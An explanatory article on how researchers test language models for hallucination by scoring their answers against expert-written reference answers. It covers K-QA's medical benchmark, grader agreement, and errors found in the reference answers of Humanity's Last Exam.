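# Testing generative AI for hallucination against expert-written reference answers

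## What hallucination is and how a test against reference answers works

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, from the words so far, which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their answers are nearly always fluent, but now and then they contain claims that are false or baseless, stated in the same tone as the rest. This is usually called hallucination. To measure how often it happens, researchers can ask subject-matter experts to answer a set of questions, put the same questions to the model, and score the model's answers against the experts'. This works much like marking an exam, except that an examiner who knows the subject can spot a false claim on a point missing from the answer key, while a comparison with a reference answer of a few sentences can't reveal such an error.

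The best-known cases of hallucination come from the courts. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). By November 2026, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases with hallucinated material. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of that year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin largely credits to better models and tools (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His database separates decisions that do not exist, false quotations, and real decisions that a filing misrepresents. Counts like these include only what a court noticed and wrote down. They cannot be used to calculate a model's hallucination rate, because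 nobody knows how many sound answers lawyers received in the same months.

### Why a model produces fluent falsehoods

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an account for general readers, stresses that this text has no labels for true and false, only examples of fluent language. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, but rare, arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow none. Predicting these facts is much like inferring a pet's birthday from its photograph, a task on which a program would always make mistakes, however advanced it was.

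The research paper behind that account turns the comparison into a proof. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from a simpler task, which is to sort a half-and-half mixture of statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can serve as the sorter, if one calls a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower bound:

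error rate ≥ 2 × (missorting rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text. For birthdays both corrections are small, since each correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. When the training text has no pattern that distinguishes valid statements from erroneous ones, a model can't avoid misclassifying some of them, and this leads to errors in the text it generates. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a model that has only been pretrained to hallucinate on at least 20% of all birthday facts, even if the training text contains no errors. The bound would not apply to a program that always answered "I don't know", but such a program would fail to predict text, which is the goal of pretraining.

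In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that these efforts have only partly succeeded because of how the field tests models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing.

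Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that can cause hallucination in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model decline to answer is on by default, and a signal for familiar names switches it off. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, the model replied, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. This evidence comes from one older model, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, so other hallucinations may well have different causes.

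Whether hallucination can be eliminated depends partly on how it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. OpenAI holds that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain by declining to answer or replying that it does not know. These positions are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as hallucination, including "I don't know", while OpenAI counts confident falsehoods.

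### Three things to check an answer against

Suppose a user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. This reply conflicts with the passage but is true of the real world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that whether a reply counts as a hallucination depends on what it is checked against.

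The oldest way to identify hallucination is to compare the output with a supplied document. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers in machine translation first used the word for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if that part is true. Most readers expect output to be judged against the facts about the world, which requires someone to find evidence for each claim.

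A reference answer is an answer that someone prepares independently of the model under test. It gives evaluators a short text to compare the model's answer with, in place of all the relevant facts about the world. The model never saw the reference answer, and the expert who wrote it did not try to include every true statement on the subject. A claim that a summary adds to its source is an error, but a claim that a model's answer adds to the reference answer may be either an invention or useful extra information.

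Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, draw the boundary in another place. For them hallucination is inconsistency with what the model had access to, and disagreement with the world is a separate problem, factual error. They divide hallucination in two. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, such as a document that the user supplied. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. Their examples show how far this can part from everyday usage:

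- A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. After the Paris Games of 2024 this is a factual error but no hallucination, because it matches the training data.
- A user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris, which is true and is an intrinsic hallucination.
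- A user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collections. This is an extrinsic hallucination.

The distinction helps identify the right fix. More recent information would correct the Tokyo answer, while the model should decline to answer the bookstore question. A test against expert answers mainly measures factual error, because the grader cannot see the training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things that do not exist. Later work, such as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), has adopted their distinction.

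Researchers are still far from agreeing on a definition of hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues use the word only for wrong answers given without any sign of doubt. They classify these errors by rephrasing the question. An error is a "semantic illusion" if some rewording produces the right answer and a "confabulation" if none does.

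Hallucination is false or unfounded content that a model presents as fact. This broad definition is the most practical one for tests against expert answers. Fabrication is the kind of hallucination in which the model invents something that does not exist, such as a study, a court case or a quotation.

### The test in five steps

The method comes from research on automatic summarisation, where programs scored a machine's summary by its overlap with summaries that people had written. Question sets with reference answers came later. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions written to provoke common misconceptions. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a supporting source, and "I don't know" counts as truthful.

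A present-day test runs as follows.

1. Researchers choose the questions. This choice fixes what the final rate is a rate of. Questions that set traps, like those of Lin and colleagues, will produce more false answers than a random sample of what users ask.
2. Experts write the reference answers, ideally before anyone has seen the model's. For scoring, it helps to divide each answer into statements, a statement being one self-contained factual claim.
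3. The researchers put the questions to the model and record its answers, together with the exact version, the settings, and whether the model could search the web. The wording matters too, since the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues describe can vanish when the question changes its phrasing.
4. A grader, who may be a person or a program, compares each answer with its reference. Three relations are possible between a reference and a claim. In entailment the reference supports the claim, in contradiction it conflicts with it, and in the neutral case it settles nothing. A claim in the neutral position is an unmentioned claim.
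5. The researchers turn the verdicts into a rate. They have to decide whether to count claims or whole answers, what to do with unmentioned claims, and how to treat abstentions.

### A made-up example

In an invented example, the question is what causes scurvy and what its signs are. The expert's answer has three statements, all well established. A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. The human body cannot make vitamin C, so it has to come from food. Swollen, bleeding gums are a typical sign.

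| | The model's answer | Relation to the expert's answer | In the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. | Entailment: repeats the first statement | True |
| (b) | The human body can make its own vitamin C. | Contradiction of the second statement | False |
| (c) | Nothing about the gums | Omission of the third statement | No claim to check |
| (d) | In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested oranges and lemons as a treatment. | Neutral: unmentioned claim | True |
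| (e) | A 2014 trial by Harland and Voss in the *Journal of Maritime Nutrition* found that one orange a day prevents scurvy. | Neutral: unmentioned claim | The trial does not exist |

The model made four claims, since (c) is only an omission. A grader who counts only contradictions of the reference finds one hallucination in the four claims, or 25%. A grader who requires the reference to support every claim finds three, or 75%. Someone who checks each claim against other sources finds two, (b) and (e), or 50%. The first two graders apply different standards, factual correctness and faithfulness, and neither gets the 50% that a reader would care about.

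Cases (d) and (e) are difficult because they relate to the expert's answer in the same way, even though one is true and the other is made up. Some definitions treat them alike. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. They class the addition as an extrinsic hallucination because the reference text lacks the date, though they grant that it may be accurate. Liu and colleagues would label a claim that nobody can evaluate "unknown" and would not automatically call it a hallucination.

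In item (e), the trial is false, but one orange a day is enough to prevent scurvy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats an invented citation as a separate failure, whether or not the claim it supports is true. Specialists do not reliably notice such citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 hallucinated citations in papers that had passed review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and classes 66 of them as invented outright.

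### False alarms, misses and kappa

Graders make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm is a sound answer that the grader marks as hallucinated, and a miss is a hallucinated answer that the grader passes. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 answers contain a hallucination and 80 are sound. A grading program misses 4 of the 20 hallucinated answers (20%) and raises false alarms on 4 of the 80 sound ones (5%). It flags 20 answers in all, 16 correctly and 4 wrongly, so it reports the correct hallucination rate of 20% even though eight of its verdicts are wrong.

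Kappa measures how far two graders agree once one has subtracted the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the second grader is an expert who grades all 100 answers without error. The program and the expert agree on 92. Each flags 20% of the answers, so by chance both would flag 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and both would pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8), for a total of 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Subtracting chance agreement matters most when hallucinations are rare. A program that passed every answer would agree with the expert on 80 of the 100, but its kappa would be 0.

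## How experts write reference answers

The scurvy example began with an expert's answer that was already divided into three statements. Writing and dividing such an answer is slow and expensive, and the experts' choices determine which errors a test can detect. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of medical questions with reference answers and documents the process unusually well, including the hours, the costs and the doctors' instructions. The models it tested are long out of date, but other researchers have continued to use its questions and its method of building references.

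### From a patient's question to a list of statements

The questions came from K Health, which runs an online clinic where patients text with physicians. Software picked out the questions and discarded those about billing or deliveries, which left about 26,000. A medical professional then read each one and kept those that a doctor could answer without knowing the patient's history, such as "How do Genital herpes and HPV differ?" A question about whether "this allergic reaction" had to do with the patient's age was removed. The final set has 1,212 questions, and doctors prepared reference answers for 201 of them in three stages.

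| Stage | Who did it | Result | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Six physicians, with another as reviewer | 201 answers, 89 words long on average | 400 | $26,000 |
| Splitting | Six other doctors, starting from GPT-4's proposals | 1,589 statements, about eight per answer | 30 | $2,000 |
| Sorting | The same six doctors | 892 "Must Have" and 697 "Nice to Have" statements | 20 | $1,500 |

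The writers had unlimited time and could consult sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers, but were not allowed to use language models. They wrote in plain words for patients. Each answer took about two hours and cost about $130 to write, and later stages brought the total to nearly $150 per question.

GPT-4 proposed how to split each answer into statements, and the doctors corrected, deleted or added statements in about 7% of cases. The facts came from the doctors, so GPT-4 influenced the form of the references more than their content. The doctors then discussed the statements until they agreed on which ones a patient must hear (Must Have) and which are only helpful (Nice to Have).

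Splitting an answer into separate statements can introduce errors. ACE inhibitors and ARBs are two kinds of blood-pressure drug, and the K-QA guidelines recommend one or the other, "but not both", for a patient who also has diabetes. If the doctors wrote a separate statement recommending each kind, a model that told the patient to take both would agree with each statement and get full marks for bad advice. The guidelines therefore keep such alternatives in a single statement. For the same reason, a condition has to stay in the same statement as the advice that depends on it, as in "if lifestyle changes are not enough, medication may be necessary".

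Experts should write independent facts as separate statements. For a traveller to Brazil, the yellow fever vaccine and the typhoid vaccine each get their own statement, so that a model that mentions only one gets credit for it. Under the guidelines, experts also leave out details that come from the question, such as the traveller's departure "next month", because a correct answer doesn't need to repeat them.

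### Two scores, and the example again

Manes and colleagues score an answer in two ways:

comprehensiveness = (Must Have statements that the answer entails) / (all Must Have statements)

hallucination score = number of reference statements, of either kind, that the answer contradicts

K-QA calls the second measure a hallucination rate, although for a single answer it is a count. In effect, a hallucination here is a contradiction of something the physician wrote.

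The grader checks whether the model's answer as a whole entails each reference statement, contradicts it or does neither. In the scurvy example, the question was about causes and signs, so a doctor would probably mark the statements about vitamin C deficiency and bleeding gums as Must Have, and the one about the body's inability to make vitamin C as Nice to Have. The model's answer entailed the first, omitted the second and contradicted the third. Its comprehensiveness is 50%, because it entailed one of the two Must Have statements, and its hallucination score is 1, because it contradicted one statement. The invented trial by Harland and Voss affects neither number, because the grader checks only the reference statements and none of them covers the trial.

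Counting reference statements also means that one false claim counts twice if it conflicts with two statements, while two false claims count once if they conflict with the same statement. Manes and colleagues point out that an empty answer gets a perfect hallucination score of 0 because it contradicts nothing. Only its comprehensiveness score, also 0, shows that the answer is bad, so neither score is very informative without the other.

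GPT-4 did the grading, and three physicians checked it by labelling 402 statements paired with 50 model answers. Any two physicians agreed on 83.2% of the labels, and a version of kappa for more than two graders was 0.70. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 83.0%, so it was about as consistent with them as they were with each other. But these figures combine all three relations, and contradictions are rare. At the study's average rate, 50 answers would contain about 14 contradictions, so GPT-4 could have missed them all and lost less than four percentage points of agreement.

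### What a score of 15.4 means

The table gives the results for the main systems. "Examples" means the prompt included three worked examples and instructions to cover special cases such as pregnancy and allergies. "Retrieval" means the model received passages from public health sites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. The last two columns convert the published hallucination score into a number of contradictions and a share of the 1,589 statements.

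| System | Comprehensiveness (%) | Hallucination score | Questions answered (%) | Contradictions | Share of statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca 7B | 31.4 | 56.7 | 100 | 114 | 7.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2 | 27.9 | 100 | 56 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5, retrieval | 50.5 | 17.9 | 89.0 | 36 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5, examples and retrieval | 62.9 | 15.4 | 96.0 | 31 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 57.5 | 23.9 | 100 | 48 | 3.0 |
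| GPT-4, examples | 67.7 | 25.4 | 100 | 51 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4, examples and retrieval | 65.2 | 24.4 | 100 | 49 | 3.1 |

The best score, 15.4, is the number of contradictions per 100 answers, not the percentage of false statements. That is about 31 contradictions in 201 answers, which Manes and colleagues round to 30, or 2% of the statements in the reference. Omissions were far more common. Even the most comprehensive system left out about a third of what the doctors considered essential.

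A rare contradiction can still be dangerous. In one case, the physician had written that combining Buspar, an anxiety drug, with Zoloft, an antidepressant, may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a harmful reaction. The model's answer was that the two drugs had no known major interactions.

Part of the apparent benefit of retrieval comes from abstention. GPT-3.5 with retrieval declined 11% of the questions, and a declined question can't produce a contradiction. Counting only the questions it answered raises its score from 17.9 to about 20, which is still lower, and so better, than the 27.9 it got without retrieval. The same correction raises the best system's score from 15.4 to 16.1.

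Some differences in the table are too small to interpret. Manes and colleagues suggest that larger GPT models introduce more hallucinations, but the results vary with the prompt. GPT-4 contradicted the reference more often than GPT-3.5 when given worked examples (51 times against 47), but less often with a plain prompt (48 against 56). A handful of grading errors could reverse either result.

### What later studies kept and what they changed

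Studies that reuse K-QA often change the scoring, so their results can't be compared directly. *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) kept the 201 questions but replaced the count of contradictions with the share of answers that contain none. GPT-4 scored 92.5% on this measure, which means that about 15 of its answers contradicted the reference at least once. Comparing that score with the 23.9 reported in the original study would not show whether the model had improved. Its comprehensiveness was 81.0%, compared with 57.5% in the original study.

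In the same study, a 13-billion-parameter version of MedAlpaca covered only 6.8% of the essential statements but scored high for factuality, because replies unrelated to the question rarely contradict the reference. Kim, Hwang and colleagues chose not to publish that score.

Other researchers have used the same format. *OLAPH* (2024) applied the Must Have and Nice to Have labels to more sets of medical questions. It used generated answers where no expert answer existed, and asked medical experts to assess the results. *GAPS* (2025) has three levels. The middle level is for qualifiers and conditions that make a recommendation precise, such as rules for adjusting it to the patient.

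A more fundamental change is to examine the model's claims as well as the reference. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, took 100 questions from K-QA and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They kept the Must Have statements to measure completeness. They measured factuality by dividing each model answer into statements and having medical residents and fellows judge every one. A statement failed if it contradicted the expert's answer or established medical knowledge, or if it was implausible or impossible to verify, so the Harland and Voss trial would have failed.

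The wider test depends more on individual judgment. The annotators agreed more on whether an answer contained a given fact than on whether a new claim was true. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.74 for completeness and 0.51 for factuality. Kim, Sohn and colleagues also acknowledge that the Must Have statements may not cover every acceptable answer. For the exam questions, GPT-4o chose which statements were essential. When a medical student independently labelled 293 of the statements, the student and GPT-4o agreed on 80.9%, with a kappa of 0.55, so what counts as essential depends a good deal on who chooses.

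In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate K-QA's reference answers to 100 questions, alongside answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Correctness | Rated as a whole | Rated sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| K-QA physicians | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The K-QA answers had almost no errors when judged sentence by sentence, which is good evidence that they can serve as a reference. However, they were rated worse than the models' answers when judged as a whole. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for correctness, because the physicians wrote the shortest answers. The raters also found that the physicians seldom warned patients about risks, and scored their whole answers 0.03 on that criterion. K-QA therefore gives a model no credit for adding a sound warning and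 may not penalize it for adding a false one.

### The physician who seemed to hallucinate

A case study from the University of California, Berkeley, shows that a score can be badly misleading when the expert doesn't know what it will measure. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) prepared 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political consultant with a doctorate in political science helped write the political questions and their answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions, and a physician supplied plausible diagnoses. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions, and an automated program scored the experts and the model on 12 metrics.

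The main metric combined four of them:

total hallucination score = claims per 100 words − references to evidence − two measures of how often the text declares itself fictional

Neither the experts nor the model labelled anything as fiction, so the last two terms were zero and the score was claims minus references.

| | Claims per 100 words | References to evidence | Total hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
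| Politics: expert | 10.71 | 1.54 | 9.18 |
| Politics: GPT-3.5 | 11.60 | 0.57 | 11.03 |
| Medicine: physician | 14.93 | 0.00 | 14.93 |
| Medicine: GPT-3.5 | 4.97 | 1.78 | 3.19 |

By this measure, the physician hallucinated more than four times as much as GPT-3.5. When the researchers asked about the missing references, he said that doctors don't cite sources to patients and, when pressed, that he would cite "med school" if he had to.

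Norman and colleagues conclude that experts should take part from the start. The politics result fits this, since the expert who had helped design the questions scored better than the model. But each field had only one expert, so we can't separate the effect of early involvement from that of professional habits. People who explain election rules are used to pointing to a statute or an official website.

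The metric has a deeper flaw that no instruction to the physician could fix, which is that its formula doesn't depend on whether claims are true. A correct answer full of facts scores worse than a vague one, and each added reference improves the score whether or not the reference exists. The study's definition of hallucination causes a related problem. It covers any statement without qualifying language that an expert judges to be incoherent, false or unverified, and "unverified" includes claims without a source. A doctor's correct diagnosis can therefore count as a hallucination if it cites nothing. K-QA's method avoids this problem because it uses the physician's answer as the standard and never scores its style.

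### What experts need to know before they write

The physician's "med school" reply suggests the first instruction, that experts should record their sources in a separate field. The answer can then sound like something a doctor would tell a patient, and anyone who later suspects the reference is wrong or out of date can check where it came from.

They also need to know how to express uncertainty. A question about election law usually has one right answer, but a patient's first description of symptoms often fits several diagnoses. The Berkeley physician's answers contained more speculative language than GPT-3.5's, and Norman and colleagues argue that a reference should reflect uncertainty where it exists. If one expert lists every plausible diagnosis and another gives only the most likely one, the same model answer can match one reference and omit part of the other. The K-QA guidelines therefore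 give each possible cause its own statement, such as "a possible cause is appendicitis". An answer that leaves out appendicitis then fails to entail that statement but does not contradict it.

The most important instruction to experts is how much to include, because doctors write briefly when left to themselves. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) compares models' answers with 948 verified answers that physicians gave to patients in real conversations. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so most of what GPT-5 wrote may have had no counterpart in the reference. A grading model rated 41.2% of GPT-5's answers correct, 47.5% partially correct and 11.3% wrong. The partially correct figure is hard to interpret, because an answer can differ from a 62-word reply in many ways without containing an error.

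More time doesn't necessarily make an expert's answer complete. HealthBench Professional is an OpenAI test with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. Instead of a single reference answer, each case has its own list of scoring criteria written by physicians (*InclusionMed*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors who wrote their own responses with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 when it ran inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Some of the cases came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have favoured the doctors taking the test.

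These scores reflect more than accuracy, so they don't prove that the doctors made more mistakes. They do suggest that an answer one physician writes spontaneously falls well short of other physicians' criteria for a good answer. Researchers who want a complete reference should therefore ask experts for particular kinds of content, such as risks, exceptions and the signs that call for urgent care. They could also ask experts for a list of criteria instead of prose.

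Finally, experts should know who the reader is and which place and date the answer applies to. K-QA's physicians wrote for patients, and answers for specialists would have contained different facts. In the Berkeley study, the answer to "Do I need ID to vote in Arizona?" would be useless for another state and may become wrong when the law changes.

### Textbook passages as a reference

At nearly $150 per question, expert-written answers give researchers good reason to look for cheaper references. One option is to have a model write the answers using facts from a textbook. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) gave Llama-70B-Instruct, an open model, paragraphs from public-domain medical textbooks and had it write a question and answer for each. Medically trained annotators then compared each pair with its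 source paragraph and flagged errors.

Of 5,543 pairs, 1,090 (19.7%) contained a hallucination, which the study defined broadly to include false, fabricated or irrelevant content and content that departed from the instructions. The annotators still gave 98.8% of the pairs the highest mark for relevance to general practice, the study's measure of plausibility.

This 19.7% differs from the usual hallucination rate because the model was given the source and was writing the reference answers. If the researchers had skipped the human check, about one reference answer in five would have been faulty. The reliability of the check is less clear. Two annotators examined about 45% of the pairs, and the study reports an average kappa of 0.92 for their verdicts on validity, but a different version of kappa applied to the same verdicts gave only 0.23.

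Checking each pair took an annotator about two minutes and cost $0.68, at $20 an hour. A K-QA reference costs more than a hundred times as much, but it takes two hours of research and writing, while the annotator only judges a short text with the source beside it. A second task, in which clinicians ranked the answers of eight models, cost $2.65 per question. Colelough and colleagues also cite an earlier project, RealMedQA, in which clinicians accepted only 19% of 1,200 generated pairs and each item cost about $9. Generating text costs almost nothing, so the price of a reference depends mainly on the expert time it takes.

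Norman and colleagues argue that the experts' time is worth paying for, even at several hundred dollars an hour. Training a large model costs far more, and the model soon becomes obsolete, whereas many research groups can use the same expert answers to test successive generations of models. Several later studies have used K-QA's 201 answers, which supports this argument. However, published answers can end up in the training data of the models they are meant to test. Kim, Sohn and colleagues checked the public questions they used for signs of memorisation and found only a few suspect items, but a set that circulates for years needs repeated checks.

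### An author's own life

On some subjects, one person knows nearly everything. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 33 models for his own biography and marked the errors. He is a software researcher at KTH, a university in Stockholm, and is not widely known, so the models could not draw on thousands of similar articles. He counts any plausible but factually incorrect information as a hallucination.

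The errors included wrong birth years, a doctorate from the wrong university, a hobby Monperrus doesn't have (photography) and awards he had never received. Thirteen models made no errors, while GPT-4 made 7, Grok 4 made 9 and the open model gpt-oss-20b made at least 10. Unlike in the usual method, no reference answer existed beforehand, so Monperrus could rule on every claim, including ones that no one would have thought to put in a reference. Comparing the answers with a prepared biography would have caught the wrong university but probably missed the photography, because biographies don't list hobbies a person doesn't have.

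The results support few conclusions about the models in general, because they rest on one prompt, one subject and one marker, and no outsider can fully verify the verdicts. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the error count doesn't distinguish models that got the facts right from models that admitted what they didn't know. Six of the thirteen error-free models used phrases such as "I don't have", which suggests that some of them avoided errors in the second way, though that may be the right behaviour.

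Monperrus then turned the errors into a different kind of reference, a list of known false claims, and asked other models to find them in the biographies. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, found 87.5% of them, and 98.7% of its reports were correct. GPT-4o-mini found 34%, and only a quarter of its reports were correct. Such a list makes it easy to test more models, but it can't reveal new false claims.

### Answers that begin as a model's draft

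An expert can save time by correcting a draft written by a model. The result looks like an expert's answer, but it is not independent of the models under test, because the expert has to notice the errors in a fluent draft that is mostly right. An expert writing from scratch may also leave things out or get them wrong, but has no particular reason to make the same mistakes as a language model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians who work with a model can become more accurate and still trust it when they shouldn't.

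When experts write a reference answer by editing a model's draft, any error they leave in skews the test in two ways. If the tested model makes the same error, its answer matches the reference and the grader misses the hallucination. If the tested model gets the point right, its answer contradicts the reference and the grader wrongly marks it as a hallucination. The test therefore favours models that resemble the one that wrote the draft.

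In the textbook study, about 20% of the drafts were faulty. If editors caught nine out of ten faulty drafts, which is optimistic, about 2% of the references would still contain an error. K-QA's best system contradicted 2% of the reference statements. The first percentage is of whole references and the second is of individual statements, but errors left in the references could easily be as numerous as the hallucinations the test is meant to count.

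How much a language model's involvement matters depends on what it contributes. In K-QA, GPT-4 divided up text that physicians had already written. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of how models handle tasks in medical records, a panel of 11 physicians reviews each task and comments on it, a language model makes the changes, and the physicians approve them or send them back. The wording therefore comes from the model, and any error the physicians miss stays in.

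Drafting with a different model from the one being tested helps somewhat. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested GPT models, so the researchers had Qwen3-Max draft the questions to avoid biases that models from one family might share. An experienced internist then approved all 160 questions in the final set, after accepting only 20 of the first 32. However, models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so a widespread misconception may well appear in both. The surest protection is to have the expert finish the answer before any model works on it, as Manes and colleagues did.

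## When the reference answer is wrong, disputed or out of date

If an expert writes the reference answer before any model attempts the question, the models' mistakes can't influence it, but the expert can still make mistakes. A grader who only compares the two texts can't notice them, and will mark a correct answer as hallucinated because it conflicts with the reference. The same can happen when specialists disagree and the expert has picked one side, or when a rule or figure has changed since the expert wrote the answer.

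### Errors in a very hard exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. They wanted an exam too hard for the best models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, each with a short answer and a worked solution. Reviewers with graduate degrees judged whether each question followed the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

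In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to Ríos (2025), *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29% and adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

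The organisers replied with lower estimates. Before the release, they had run two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from leading American universities solved the questions from scratch. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The organisers' final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, or about 385 questions. For a subset in biology, chemistry and health, where several reviewers checked each question, the estimate was about 18%. Counting every question that at least one reviewer disputed would have raised it to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

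Phan and colleagues argue that a lone reviewer often lacks essential information, such as a decades-old paper that another reviewer happens to know, which is a fair objection to the 29%. They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience and are hard to confirm in the literature. This is a weakness in a test of hallucination, because outsiders who can't check the reference can't tell whether a model that disagrees with it has made something up.

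Part of the problem is that the organisers, to keep the exam hard, rejected questions that leading models could answer. A question with a wrong reference answer passes this filter easily, because a model that gets it right doesn't match the reference. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 got past the models. If, hypothetically, only 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of these got through, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. Any test that keeps only the questions models fail will increase its share of wrong reference answers in this way.

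### What happened when researchers corrected the exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Where the researchers found a fault in a reference answer, the answer was usually incorrect, and much less often vague, incomplete or badly formatted.

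They then gave the old and new versions of the text-only questions to several models.

| Model | Whole set, old (%) | Whole set, new (%) | Changed questions, old (%) | Changed questions, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

The last two columns cover only questions where the researchers had changed the wording or the reference answer. Most models gained about a quarter as much on the whole set as on these questions, which implies that about a quarter of the text-only exam had a fault that could affect the score. The models' ranking on the whole set stayed the same, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The gains may be somewhat too large, because leading models helped to check the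 answers and propose repairs, and a repair that matches the models' answers will raise their scores, though human experts made the final decisions.

The corrections also made the models look less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28. When the reference is wrong, a confident correct answer is scored as a confident error, and researchers who define hallucination that way would count it as one.

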